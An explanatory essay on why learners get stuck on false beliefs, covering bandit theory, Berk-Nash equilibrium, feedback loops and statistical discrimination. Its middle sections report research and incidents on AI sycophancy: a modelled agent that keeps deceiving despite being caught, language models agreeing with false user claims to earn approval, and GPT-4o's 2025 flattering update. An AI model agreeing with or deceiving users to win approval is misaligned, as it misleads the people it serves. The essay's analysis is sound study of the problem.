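A greedy learner can also fail when its initial expectations are accurate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's initial beliefs correctly describe how often actions of each kind turn out well or badly. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if it expects a reward of 0.7 from the first action and 0.5 from the second, there is at least a 20% chance that it never tries the second.

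To prove this, let D be the first action's expected advantage over the second, given the data so far. D starts at 0.2, and new data can move it up or down but leave it unchanged on average. So if we stop each learner when it first tries the second action, or at the end if it never does, D still averages 0.2. A greedy learner tries the second action only when D is zero or negative, so the positive average must come from learners that never try it. Since D can't exceed 1, they must make up at least 20% of the total. Many of them are right to stay with the first action, but for some the second is better.

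### Learners that plan ahead

A learner that plans ahead will experiment, but it may stop too soon. Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) considers a shop choosing between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop discounts future profits and follows the best possible plan for earning and learning, but it still has a positive probability of settling on the wrong price for good. Two shops that both plan this way in identical markets can therefore end up charging different prices.

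The lending example shows why. Suppose the lender thinks group B's repayment rate is equally likely to be 85% or 70%, and values the profit on each loan at 99% of the profit on the one before. A loan then loses about 3 on average, so a greedy lender would refuse to lend at once. A patient lender makes some loans, because if the rate is 85%, it can earn an average of 6.25 on each of many later applicants. Every repayment raises the odds that the rate is 85% by about a fifth, and every default halves them.

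If the repayment rate is 85%, lending forever is worth 6.25/(1 − 0.99) = 625. If it is 70%, the next loan loses 12.50 on average. Even if a single loan would reveal the true rate, it isn't worth making once the odds on 85% fall below 12.50 to 625, or 1 to 50. The lender then refuses everyone, so it gets no new repayment data and the odds never change.

We can calculate a minimum for how often the lender stops lending when the true repayment rate is 85%. The odds against 85% start at 1 and, on average, stay at 1 as data come in. In cases where the lender never stops, the odds eventually fall to zero, so the average must come from the unlucky cases where the odds pass 50 and the lender stops. A default only doubles the odds, so they are at most 100 at that point, and the unlucky cases must make up at least 1% of the total. For a lender that valued each loan at 99.9% of the one before, the minimum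 risk would be 0.1%. More patience makes the risk smaller, but it doesn't disappear as long as the lender discounts the future at all.

A learner can have a short horizon even without discounting. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of people who each make a few decisions and then leave, such as people who try several prompts on an AI system and share the results. Each person experiments when it might improve their own later attempts, and everyone sees all the earlier results. The group can still abandon the better option for good, however many attempts each person gets, although the proven minimum probability of this shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts per person grows.

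This result assumes that each attempt has a small cost and that people can skip attempts. Without those assumptions, the group can succeed by accident. For instance, if people care only about their best result, someone who succeeds on the first attempt has no reason to prefer either option on the next. People who then choose at random keep testing both options.

### When varied cases do the exploring

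So far, every applicant from group B has looked the same to the lender. Real applicants differ, and those differences can correct a greedy learner's mistaken belief. Suppose the lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from income, but wrongly subtracts 15 percentage points for anyone in group B. A group B applicant whose income indicates a 96% chance gets an estimate of 81%, just enough for a loan. Borrowers like this repay 96% of the time, much more often than the lender expected, so the next version of the model subtracts less. The lender then approves more applicants from group B and learns more about the group, without deliberately exploring.

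Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state a condition under which this always works for two actions. Write X for the list of numbers that describes a case, such as income and age. Each action's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with its own weights. If u is the difference between the learner's estimated weights for the two actions, the first action gets the cases with X·u ≥ 0. The condition, covariate diversity, is that for some λ > 0 and every possible u,

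the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1(X·u ≥ 0)] is at least λ.

Here 1(X·u ≥ 0) equals 1 for cases that go to the first action and 0 for the rest. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much those cases vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore requires that however wrong the learner's estimates are, each action still gets a varied set of cases, which implies that it gets at least a fixed share of all cases. The learner can then estimate both sets of weights more and more accurately, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, which is the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve.

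*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that a little random variation can be enough to keep a greedy learner from getting stuck. In its model, an adversary chooses the features of every option in each round, and a small amount of random noise then changes each feature. If the same weights apply to all options, a greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A lender that had to make one loan a day, and used the same formula to compare all the day's applicants, would be in this position, and every loan would teach it something about the formula.

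If each action has its own weights, the learner also needs some initial trials of every action. The number needed depends on the noise and the size of the weights, but not on the total number of decisions. Kannan and colleagues find cases in which, without enough of these trials, regret has a substantial chance of growing linearly with the number of decisions. Lending and refusing are separate actions in this sense, because a lender learns nothing about who repays by refusing a loan.

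When the cases are varied enough, deliberate exploration may help very little. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that a greedy learner then does almost as well as the best possible algorithm for the same problem. The theory of decoys helps explain why. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if each option's features vary in every direction, independently of the other options, the data from any policy are enough to work out all the weights in a shared formula. No false hypothesis can then match all the data, so there are no decoys.

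Greedy methods have also done well in large tests. A 2021 paper by Alberto Bietti and colleagues compared bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from medicine, language processing and other fields. Bastani and colleagues, citing a 2018 version, report that the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them. This is good evidence that deliberate exploration often loses more reward than it gains. It is weaker evidence about lending, because the cases in a fixed dataset keep coming whatever the learner decides, whereas people who expect a refusal may stop applying.

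Covariate diversity is also a much stronger condition than it sounds. Kannan and colleagues point out that it implies every linear policy takes each action in at least a fixed share of cases. The condition therefore excludes the case we are worried about, in which a lender refuses a whole group. It fails for any model with a constant term, an amount added to every estimate, because the learner never takes the action if its estimate of that term is low enough. The lender that subtracts 15 points can recover because a few members of group B still qualify. If it subtracted more than 20, even an applicant who was certain to repay would fall below the 80% cutoff, and the accidental exploration would stop.

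Noise doesn't help with a feature like group membership, which doesn't vary slightly from one application to the next. Because a firm may not know in advance whether its cases vary enough for it to learn without experimenting, Bastani and colleagues propose a learner that is greedy at first and starts experimenting only if a statistical test suggests that its estimates are failing to converge.

The learner must also be able to generalise from the cases it accepts to those it refuses. The lender could correct its penalty because its model applied the same one at every income. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common, even with varied cases, when the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar results. A lender that assumed only this would learn little about low earners in group B from repayments by high earners in the group, and it could go on refusing the low earners.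 A lender using a simple formula avoids this by drawing conclusions about everyone from the few who got loans, but those conclusions are reliable only if the formula is right.

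## When the model is too simple to express the truth

When a model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the truth, more data can only help the learner choose among false hypotheses. The lender's model is misspecified because it uses a single repayment rate for group B, and no amount of repayment data will correct that. No single rate fits both the wage earners, who make up two thirds of the group and repay 95% of the time, and the seasonal workers, who repay 65% of the time.

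### The least bad hypothesis

Such a learner ends up with the hypothesis that makes its data least surprising. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth does. For each observation, take the probability that the truth gives it, divide by the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the data that the truth produces. For loans with a true repayment rate q and an estimated rate r, it is

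D(q, r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This is zero if r = q and positive otherwise. If the lender lends to everyone in group B, the average divergence of a single rate r is

⅔ D(0.95, r) + ⅓ D(0.65, r).

The smallest value is about 0.075, at r = 0.85. Because it is above zero, evidence against the model keeps accumulating. After 100 loans, the records are typically about 1,700 times as likely under the two true rates as under a single rate of 85%. But a lender that considers only single rates never makes this comparison. It finds that 85% fits better than 80% or 90%, and grows more confident in 85% as it makes more loans.

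The best-fitting rate also depends on who received loans. If half the loans had gone to seasonal workers, the best single rate would be 80%, where the lender just breaks even. If more than half had, the lender would stop lending to the whole group, including the wage earners who repay 95% of the time.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined this account of learning with the idea of equilibrium. Half of the name comes from Robert Berk, a statistician who in 1966 studied what happens to beliefs when every hypothesis is false. Write σ(x) for the share of the time that an agent takes action x, and D(x, θ) for the divergence between the true results of x and those that hypothesis θ predicts. The overall misfit of θ is

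K(σ, θ) = sum over x of σ(x) · D(x, θ).

A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Best response: every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- Best fit: the belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest possible K(σ, θ).

Self-confirming equilibrium has the same first condition as Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it requires the belief to agree with everything the agent observes, so the misfit must be zero. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the smallest misfit may be above zero. The agent then keeps the hypothesis that fits best, even though its own data may contradict every hypothesis it has.

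If the truth is among the hypotheses, the smallest misfit is zero, and Esponda and Pouzo prove that every Berk-Nash equilibrium is then self-confirming. If the data also determine what every untried action would do, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if Bayesian learners' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not establish whether it will converge.

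### Why more experiments may not help

A misspecified learner can keep testing a false belief and never give it up. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for revenue of 20. It correctly assumes that average sales at price x follow a line, a − bx, but wrongly assumes that a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4.

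If the monopolist always charges 2, the line that best fits its data predicts sales of 10 units at the high price. Those sales would bring in 100, so the monopolist raises its price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits its data predicts that the low price would earn more, so it lowers its price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one, and it expects to earn about 67 from either price. It keeps trying the high price even though that price earns only 20 on average. A steeper line would fit the high-price results better, but within the limits on a and b it would fit the low-price results worse, and nearly all the data come from the low price.

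Another example adapts a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance, and the quality of the performances varies at random. Whatever the instructor says, the student usually does better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. An instructor who doesn't know this will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm. The instructor regularly uses both praise and criticism and sees every result, and data from more students would only strengthen the mistaken belief.

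A false model affects behaviour only if it changes which action looks best, so some false models are harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who wrongly believes that every extra pound of income is taxed at the same rate. This taxpayer still chooses the right amount of work if they learn the correct average rate on extra income near what they already earn. But a taxpayer who mistakes the share of total income paid in tax for this rate will work too much under a progressive tax.

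### An assistant that ties honesty to agreement

Developers often train chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One known problem is sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) uses Berk-Nash equilibrium to explain how an assistant might keep agreeing even if users preferred honesty.

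In the paper's model, a user says something false, and the assistant either agrees or gives an honest correction. The user then approves or disapproves. The assistant's goal is approval, and it assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. Because these two probabilities must sum to 1, the assistant cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

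Suppose users in fact approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of honest ones. Under the assistant's assumption, approval of an agreeing answer and disapproval of an honest one both have probability θ. It therefore treats both as evidence that users want agreement, and its best-fitting θ is the share of all its answers that lead to one of these two results. If π is the share of answers in which it agrees, then

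θ\* = 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.4π.

Agreement looks better to the assistant if θ\* is above 0.5, which happens if π is above 0.75. Constant agreement and constant honesty can therefore both last. An assistant that always agrees arrives at θ\* = 0.6, expects users to approve of honesty only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest arrives at θ\* = 0.2 and stays honest.

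An assistant that always agrees is also in a self-confirming equilibrium, because it gets exactly the 60% approval it expects. The misspecification shows up only when the assistant explores. Suppose it gives honest answers in 10% of cases. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 agree with the user and 540 of these get approval, while 20 of the 100 honest answers get disapproval. The assistant counts all 560 of these results as evidence for agreeing, so θ\* = 0.56 and it keeps agreeing in the other 90% of cases. It would have to give honest answers more than a quarter of the time before its own data led it to favour them.

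An assistant that estimated each approval rate separately would not have this problem. After 100 honest answers, it would put the approval rate for honesty at about 80%, give or take 4 points, and switch to honesty. Even one honest answer in a thousand would eventually be enough, as long as the assistant kept exploring.

The 10% exploration produces the evidence needed to correct the one-parameter assistant, but the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. If θ were 0.56, users would approve of about 44 of the 100 honest answers. They approve of 80, which is more than seven standard deviations too many. An engineer who looked at the honest answers separately would see the error at once. If the two kinds of answer had equal total weight, θ\* would be 0.4 and the assistant would choose honesty. In this model, equal weighting always leads to the answer that users approve of more often.

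### When behaviour cycles

The outcome depends on whether each true approval rate is above or below 50%. The last column of this table describes an assistant that estimates the two rates separately and has tried each kind of answer often enough to know its approval rate.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | One-parameter assistant | Assistant with two separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
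| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Is honest | Is honest |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Keeps either habit | Picks the answer with the higher rate |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth | Picks the answer with the higher rate |

The assistant switches because it counts every disapproval of one kind of answer as evidence for the other. Suppose users approve of 30% of agreeing answers and 40% of honest ones, so that θ\* = 0.6 − 0.3π. If the assistant always agrees, θ\* is 0.3 and honesty looks better. If it is always honest, θ\* is 0.6 and agreement looks better. If each version learned only from its predecessor's data, the versions would alternate between always agreeing and always being honest.

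Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists in this case, meaning that the assistant can't settle on either answer alone. An assistant that pooled all its past data would keep switching between the two, but it would agree about a third of the time overall. At that share, θ\* is exactly 0.5 and the assistant is indifferent between the two answers. This is a mixed equilibrium like the monopolist's.

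Xu and colleagues conclude that to prevent sycophancy, developers must both reward honesty more than agreement and push the reward rate for agreement below 50%. That threshold comes entirely from the assistant's assumption that the two rates add up to 1. If it assumed they added up to 1.4, the true rates of 60% and 80% would be among its hypotheses, and any lasting exploration would lead it to honesty. More generally, exploration can fail when a model's assumptions make results from one action count as evidence about another.

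The paper also models an agent that can be honest or deceive. Honesty always earns a reward of 10, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone catches the agent. Deception is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 60%, so deception loses 20 on average, but the agent's model cannot represent a chance above 10%. Its estimate stays at 10%, so deception seems to earn 80 on average. The agent keeps deceiving no matter how often it is caught, even though every attempt tests its belief.

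### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a simulated user expressed a false belief, for instance that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or to correct it. A program then gave a reward of 0 or 1, with a fixed probability of a 1 for each choice. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and the questions, choices and scores from the model's last ten rounds.

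The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities. For each, they ran ten episodes of 50 rounds and measured behaviour in the last ten rounds. Across both experiments, they report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions.

The results broadly matched the theory. When only honesty usually earned a reward, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. When only agreement usually earned one, the models agreed almost all the time. When both usually earned rewards, the rate varied widely between episodes, as expected if either habit can last. The models changed their answers most often when both choices usually failed.

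The models' weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so they learned only from the ten rounds in the prompt. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing work that treats learning within a prompt as a form of Bayesian updating. Even if that is right, the results show how a model reacts to a short list of recent scores, not what months of training on user feedback would do.

Other explanations also fit the results. A greedy learner with two separate estimates can get stuck on agreement when both choices usually succeed, because it has little reason to try honesty. A rule that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure would switch most often when both choices usually fail. Neither explanation requires the two approval rates to add up to 1. The experiment never forced the model to answer honestly. A better test would do so in one round out of ten, show the model a long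 history, and check whether it kept agreeing when honesty clearly earned more.

The second experiment used the deception game with three prompts. The "overconfident" prompt put the risk below 10% and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Models given this prompt kept deceiving almost every time, even when the program caught every attempt. The "pessimistic" prompt put the risk above 90%, and models given it almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed instructions about what to believe, but they are weak evidence that models have such fixed beliefs without the instructions.

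### Does one parameter describe a language model?

The example with θ doesn't literally describe a language model, which has billions of parameters and whose design doesn't force it to treat approval of honesty as the opposite of approval of agreement. Many training methods never estimate anything like θ. They generate several answers to the same prompt, score them, and make the better ones more likely. If honest answers win approval 80% of the time and agreeing ones 60%, this kind of training favours honesty, as long as the model still produces some honest answers to compare. An assistant that has stopped producing honest answers is stuck for the usual reason that it doesn't explore.

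Xu and colleagues argue that earlier training leads language models to confuse user satisfaction with agreement. That may be true, but a strong initial belief is different from a misspecified model. A learner that starts out 99% sure that users prefer agreement will revise that belief after enough honest answers succeed, whereas the one-parameter assistant with 10% exploration never will. An experiment with a memory of ten rounds can't distinguish the two cases.

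The model more plausibly describes the feedback that developers collect. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked an answer because it was correct, kind or flattering. If developers use it as their only measure of quality, they combine several qualities into one score, much as the assistant in the model does. More thumbs-ups then give a more precise estimate of what users like, but never show where that differs from what is accurate or good for them.

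### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

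If users gave higher ratings to agreeable answers, GPT-4o had correctly learned what would earn a reward. This would be the case in the table where agreement wins approval and honesty often doesn't, so even a perfectly specified learner would agree with them. The mistake would then have been OpenAI's belief that higher-rated answers were better.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly relied on this assumption too. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The test suggested that people liked the new version, but a test that asks people what they like would give the same result for any flattering assistant. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

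The best evidence from outside the loop came from expert testers, who talked to the model before the launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the positive numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April and watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It could recover quickly because it still had the old version, and because its staff could compare the new version's answers with a written specification that discourages sycophancy. The user feedback that helped expose the problem was broader than the ratings in the training data and came from many more people than took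 part in the A/B test.

In its first statement, the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its forum). This suggests another limit on what ratings can show. However many ratings of single answers a company collects, it will learn little from them about the effects of months of conversations.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

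Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer record of retraining on user data. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each launch, the team collected conversations, asked trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and built a reward model that predicted these choices. It then trained the next version to score well on the reward model. Users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue the conversation, played a smaller part in selecting training examples.

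The reward model encodes beliefs about what makes a reply engaging, and some of them were false. For instance, it favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. The team fixed this by collecting extra comparisons that targeted this error and adding training examples based on failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

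The reward model also went out of date quickly. The version trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply in later interactive chats only 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Training on each new batch of comparisons raised accuracy on that batch to between 63% and 67%. Nie and colleagues could keep optimising their chatbot only because annotators kept supplying new judgements.

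The team's clearest failure was version 12. On a sample of user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a randomised test on real users, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, then fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the new version's scores from the first reward model without making it more engaging. The new version also used many more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

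The randomised tests gave Meta useful evidence from outside the reward model. Seven of the eight versions launched to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% in depth. The tests measured engagement, which was also the training goal, so they could identify replies that the reward model scored highly but that didn't keep people talking. They couldn't show whether the conversations were accurate or good for users.

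Other measurements give a little information about accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 83.6% to 79.5%. Thumbs-up and engagement figures would not have shown these losses, which Nie and colleagues accept as a trade-off because the product is for social conversation.

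### People and models learning from each other

In all these cases, developers can at least compare the model with people whose judgement it hasn't changed. This becomes harder if users adopt an assistant's opinions and the next version learns from those users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a whole population with a false belief that is hard to abandon.

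In one mathematical model, an assistant and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every person takes a new measurement with some random error. The assistant combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. The people treat the assistant as an independent source, although its answer comes from their own earlier estimates. Because their model of where the information comes from is misspecified, they count the same evidence again and again.

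Whether the group learns the truth depends on how much the people and the assistant trust each other. Suppose there are M people, the assistant gives each person's estimate a fraction λ₁ of the weight its stated confidence implies, and each person gives the assistant's answer a fraction λ₂. Everyone eventually learns the truth if M · λ₁ · λ₂ is at most 1, but they settle on a false value with certainty if it is above 1. With 100 people and both fractions at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. The assistant then counts the 100 people's estimates as 10, and each person counts those 10 as one, so the group's old opinions come back to each person at full strength. With any more trust, this recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. The errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh all later measurements.

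As with the monopolist, new evidence keeps arriving but doesn't correct the belief. But people in this model never learn to trust the assistant less when their own measurements keep disagreeing with it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population doesn't necessarily pass the threshold. Fact-checking, and knowledge that assistants acquire independently of human opinions, would also counteract the loop.

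They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial question from Reddit. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported the summary back to them. The opinions moved towards one extreme on all four questions tested. The copies received no facts from outside the conversation, and the questions were largely matters of judgement, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. The simulation shows how a group of language models can come to agree, but it is a weak test of whether they would keep a false belief when given evidence against it.

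Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. If the models were learning from users and influencing them in turn, this variety might begin to fall faster whenever a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which they had enough data.

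The other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. A loss of variety could also mean that people were learning something true. To find out whether the loop spreads false beliefs, researchers would have to ask participants questions whose answers are known from a source that neither the users nor the assistant had influenced.

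## Self-fulfilling stereotypes and predictions

Most of the false beliefs described so far had no effect on the facts. But people respond to how they expect others to treat them, so a belief about a group can change the group's behaviour until the belief is true. More data will not correct such a belief, because the data are consistent with it.

### Arrow's theory of discrimination

Economists first studied these beliefs in the labour market. Gary Becker had argued in 1957 that employers discriminate because they dislike certain workers. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that employers may discriminate without disliking anyone, if one group is less skilled on average or harder to assess. Kenneth Arrow showed that employers could come to hold different but correct beliefs about two groups that started out identical. He presented the theory at a Princeton conference in 1971 and published a revised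 version in 1973 in *Discrimination in labor markets*, edited by Ashenfelter and Rees.

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) explains the theory using a firm with skilled and unskilled jobs and workers from two groups. Workers can learn the skilled job at a cost that varies from person to person, but the distribution of costs is the same in both groups. The firm can see which group a worker belongs to, but it has to pay for a test to find out whether the worker has the skill. It pays the skilled wage only to workers who have the skill.

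Write v for the value of a skilled worker's output, r for the cost of a test, and π for the share of a group that the firm expects to be skilled. The firm has to test 1/π workers on average to find a skilled one, so competition between firms brings the group's skilled wage to

w = v − r/π.

Workers train if this wage exceeds the unskilled wage by more than their cost of training. The group is in equilibrium if the share who train equals the share the firm expected.

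Suppose v is 100, a test costs 16 and the unskilled job pays 40. In each group, 40% of workers can train at a cost of 10, another 40% at a cost of 30, and the rest at a cost of 50. If the firm expects 80% of a group to be skilled, it pays 80 for the skilled job. Training then raises a worker's pay by 40, so everyone with a cost of 10 or 30 trains, and 80% of the group is skilled. If the firm expects 40%, it pays 60. Training then raises pay by only 20, so just the workers with a cost of 10 train, and 40% of the group is skilled. The firm can therefore correctly expect 80% of one group and 40% of the other to be skilled.

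Fang and Moro point out a flaw in Arrow's version. Unskilled workers who applied for the skilled job would get nothing once the firm had tested them, so they should all take the unskilled job instead, which would leave the firm with nobody to screen out.

### Coate and Loury's model

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, avoid this problem by making the test imperfect, so that an unqualified worker has some chance of getting the better job. They also fix the wage for each job, because equal-pay laws make it hard to pay two groups differently for the same work. Discrimination in their model affects who gets the better job. It works as follows:

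1. Each worker decides whether to pay a cost to become qualified. G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less, and it is the same for both groups.
2. An employer sees each worker's group and test score. Write F_q(s) for the share of qualified workers who score below s, and F_u(s) for the share of unqualified workers who do. Qualified workers tend to score higher, so F_u(s) is the larger of the two.
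3. The employer gives the better job to everyone who scores at least s. It gains from each qualified worker in that job and loses from each unqualified one. The larger the share π of a group that it expects to be qualified, the lower it sets the standard s\*(π), because a middling score is then more likely to come from a qualified worker.
4. The better job is worth ω to a worker. Qualifying raises the chance of getting it by F_u(s) − F_q(s), so workers qualify if their cost is at most ω times this difference.

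An equilibrium is a belief π that produces itself:

π = G(ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]), where s = s\*(π).

This equation can have several solutions. Employers may then be at a high solution for one group and a low one for the other, which Coate and Loury call a negative stereotype. The low solution is worse for both the group and employers, because the group's workers are less likely to get good jobs and employers have fewer qualified workers to choose from. Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure between employers and that group. In this model, solving it would not hurt the other group.

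### An example from lending

Suppose applicants for a loan can invest in their ability to repay it, for instance by training for a steadier job. Only those who invest will repay. The loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and applicants' costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender can't see who has invested, but it has a screening test that 90% of investors and 30% of other applicants pass. The lender breaks even if 60% of its borrowers repay.

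If a share π of the group invests, the share of repayers among those who pass is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.3(1 − π)) = 3π / (1 + 2π).

This reaches 60% when π is one third. The lender therefore approves the applicants who pass if at least a third of the group invests, and otherwise refuses everyone. (It would approve applicants who failed the test only if more than 91% of the group invested, which never happens here.)

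If applicants expect the lender to approve a share a of those who pass, investing raises their chance of a loan from 0.3a to 0.9a. The gain is 0.6a, and because costs are spread evenly, a share 0.6a of the group invests.

| Share of passing applicants approved | Share of the group that invests | Repayment rate among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 15% | 34.6% |
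| 50% | 30% | 56.3% |
| 55.6% (5/9) | 33.3% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 81.8% |

The top and bottom rows are both equilibria. If applicants expect the lender to approve everyone who passes, 60% invest and 82% of those who pass would repay, so the lender wants to approve them. If they expect it to refuse everyone, nobody invests, so the lender is right to refuse.

There is a third equilibrium at an approval rate of exactly 5/9, where the lender breaks even, but it is unstable. If slightly more than a third of the group invested, the lender would approve everyone who passed, and if slightly fewer did, it would approve nobody. Coate and Loury doubt that such unstable equilibria explain lasting discrimination, because small errors of judgement by employers would disrupt them.

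### Why a small trial confirms the belief

The lender that wrongly dropped group B could have discovered its mistake with a modest number of extra loans, because 85% of the group was ready to repay from the start. The lender in the new example doesn't have many good borrowers to find. If it announces that it will approve 5% of those who pass the test, only 3% of the group invests. Non-investors then make up most of those who pass, and only 8.5% of the trial's borrowers repay, a bad result that the lender expected.

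Making the trial larger helps only if applicants expect it. If the lender secretly approved everyone who passed, all of them would default, because they made their decisions expecting to be refused. Lending is worthwhile only if applicants expect an approval rate of at least 5/9.

One lender among many may be unable to raise expectations that far. Suppose ten lenders of equal size serve the group, and applicants can't tell in advance which one they will deal with. If five lenders approve everyone who passes and the other five refuse them, the expected approval rate is 50% and the five that approve applicants lose money. If a sixth joined them, the rate would rise to 60% and all six would make a profit. Coate and Loury similarly argue that even an employer that fully understood the situation couldn't change it alone. They add that an employer whose own decisions set its workers' incentives,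 as with promotions inside the firm, could learn a lot by trying different standards.

This is also why better feedback doesn't remove the low equilibrium. In the self-confirming equilibria described earlier, players could be wrong about whatever their feedback didn't cover. Here the lender and the applicants are right about how the other is behaving, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a similar-looking model in which a trial could test the firm's belief. A firm chooses between two workers who seem almost equally good, in a job such as flying a plane, where it learns about a worker mostly when something goes wrong. It keeps the worker it picks first unless that happens, so it may never learn anything about the other. But the other worker's ability doesn't depend on the firm's opinion, so the firm could learn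 about it by giving them the job for a while.

### How a quota can lower investment

If low expectations cause low investment, forcing employers to treat the groups more equally seems like a remedy. The best rule would require the same test standard for everyone, so that workers in both groups would have the same reasons to qualify and would do so at the same rate. Coate and Loury think a regulator could rarely enforce this, because it can see who got the better job but not everything the employer knew about each candidate. They therefore study a quota, which requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group.

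In one of their examples, a test has three possible results. Suppose 70% of qualified workers pass and 30% get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. The job is worth 0.9 to a worker, costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an employer wants at least a 75% chance that a worker is qualified.

Employers hire majority workers whose results are unclear. A qualified majority worker is then certain to get the job, and an unqualified one has a 20% chance, so qualifying is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and 72% of the majority qualify. About 79% of the majority's unclear results then come from qualified workers, so employers are right to accept them. Employers require a clear pass from minority workers, for whom qualifying is worth only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so 63% of the minority qualify. Only 72% of the minority's unclear results then come from qualified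 workers, and employers are right to reject them.

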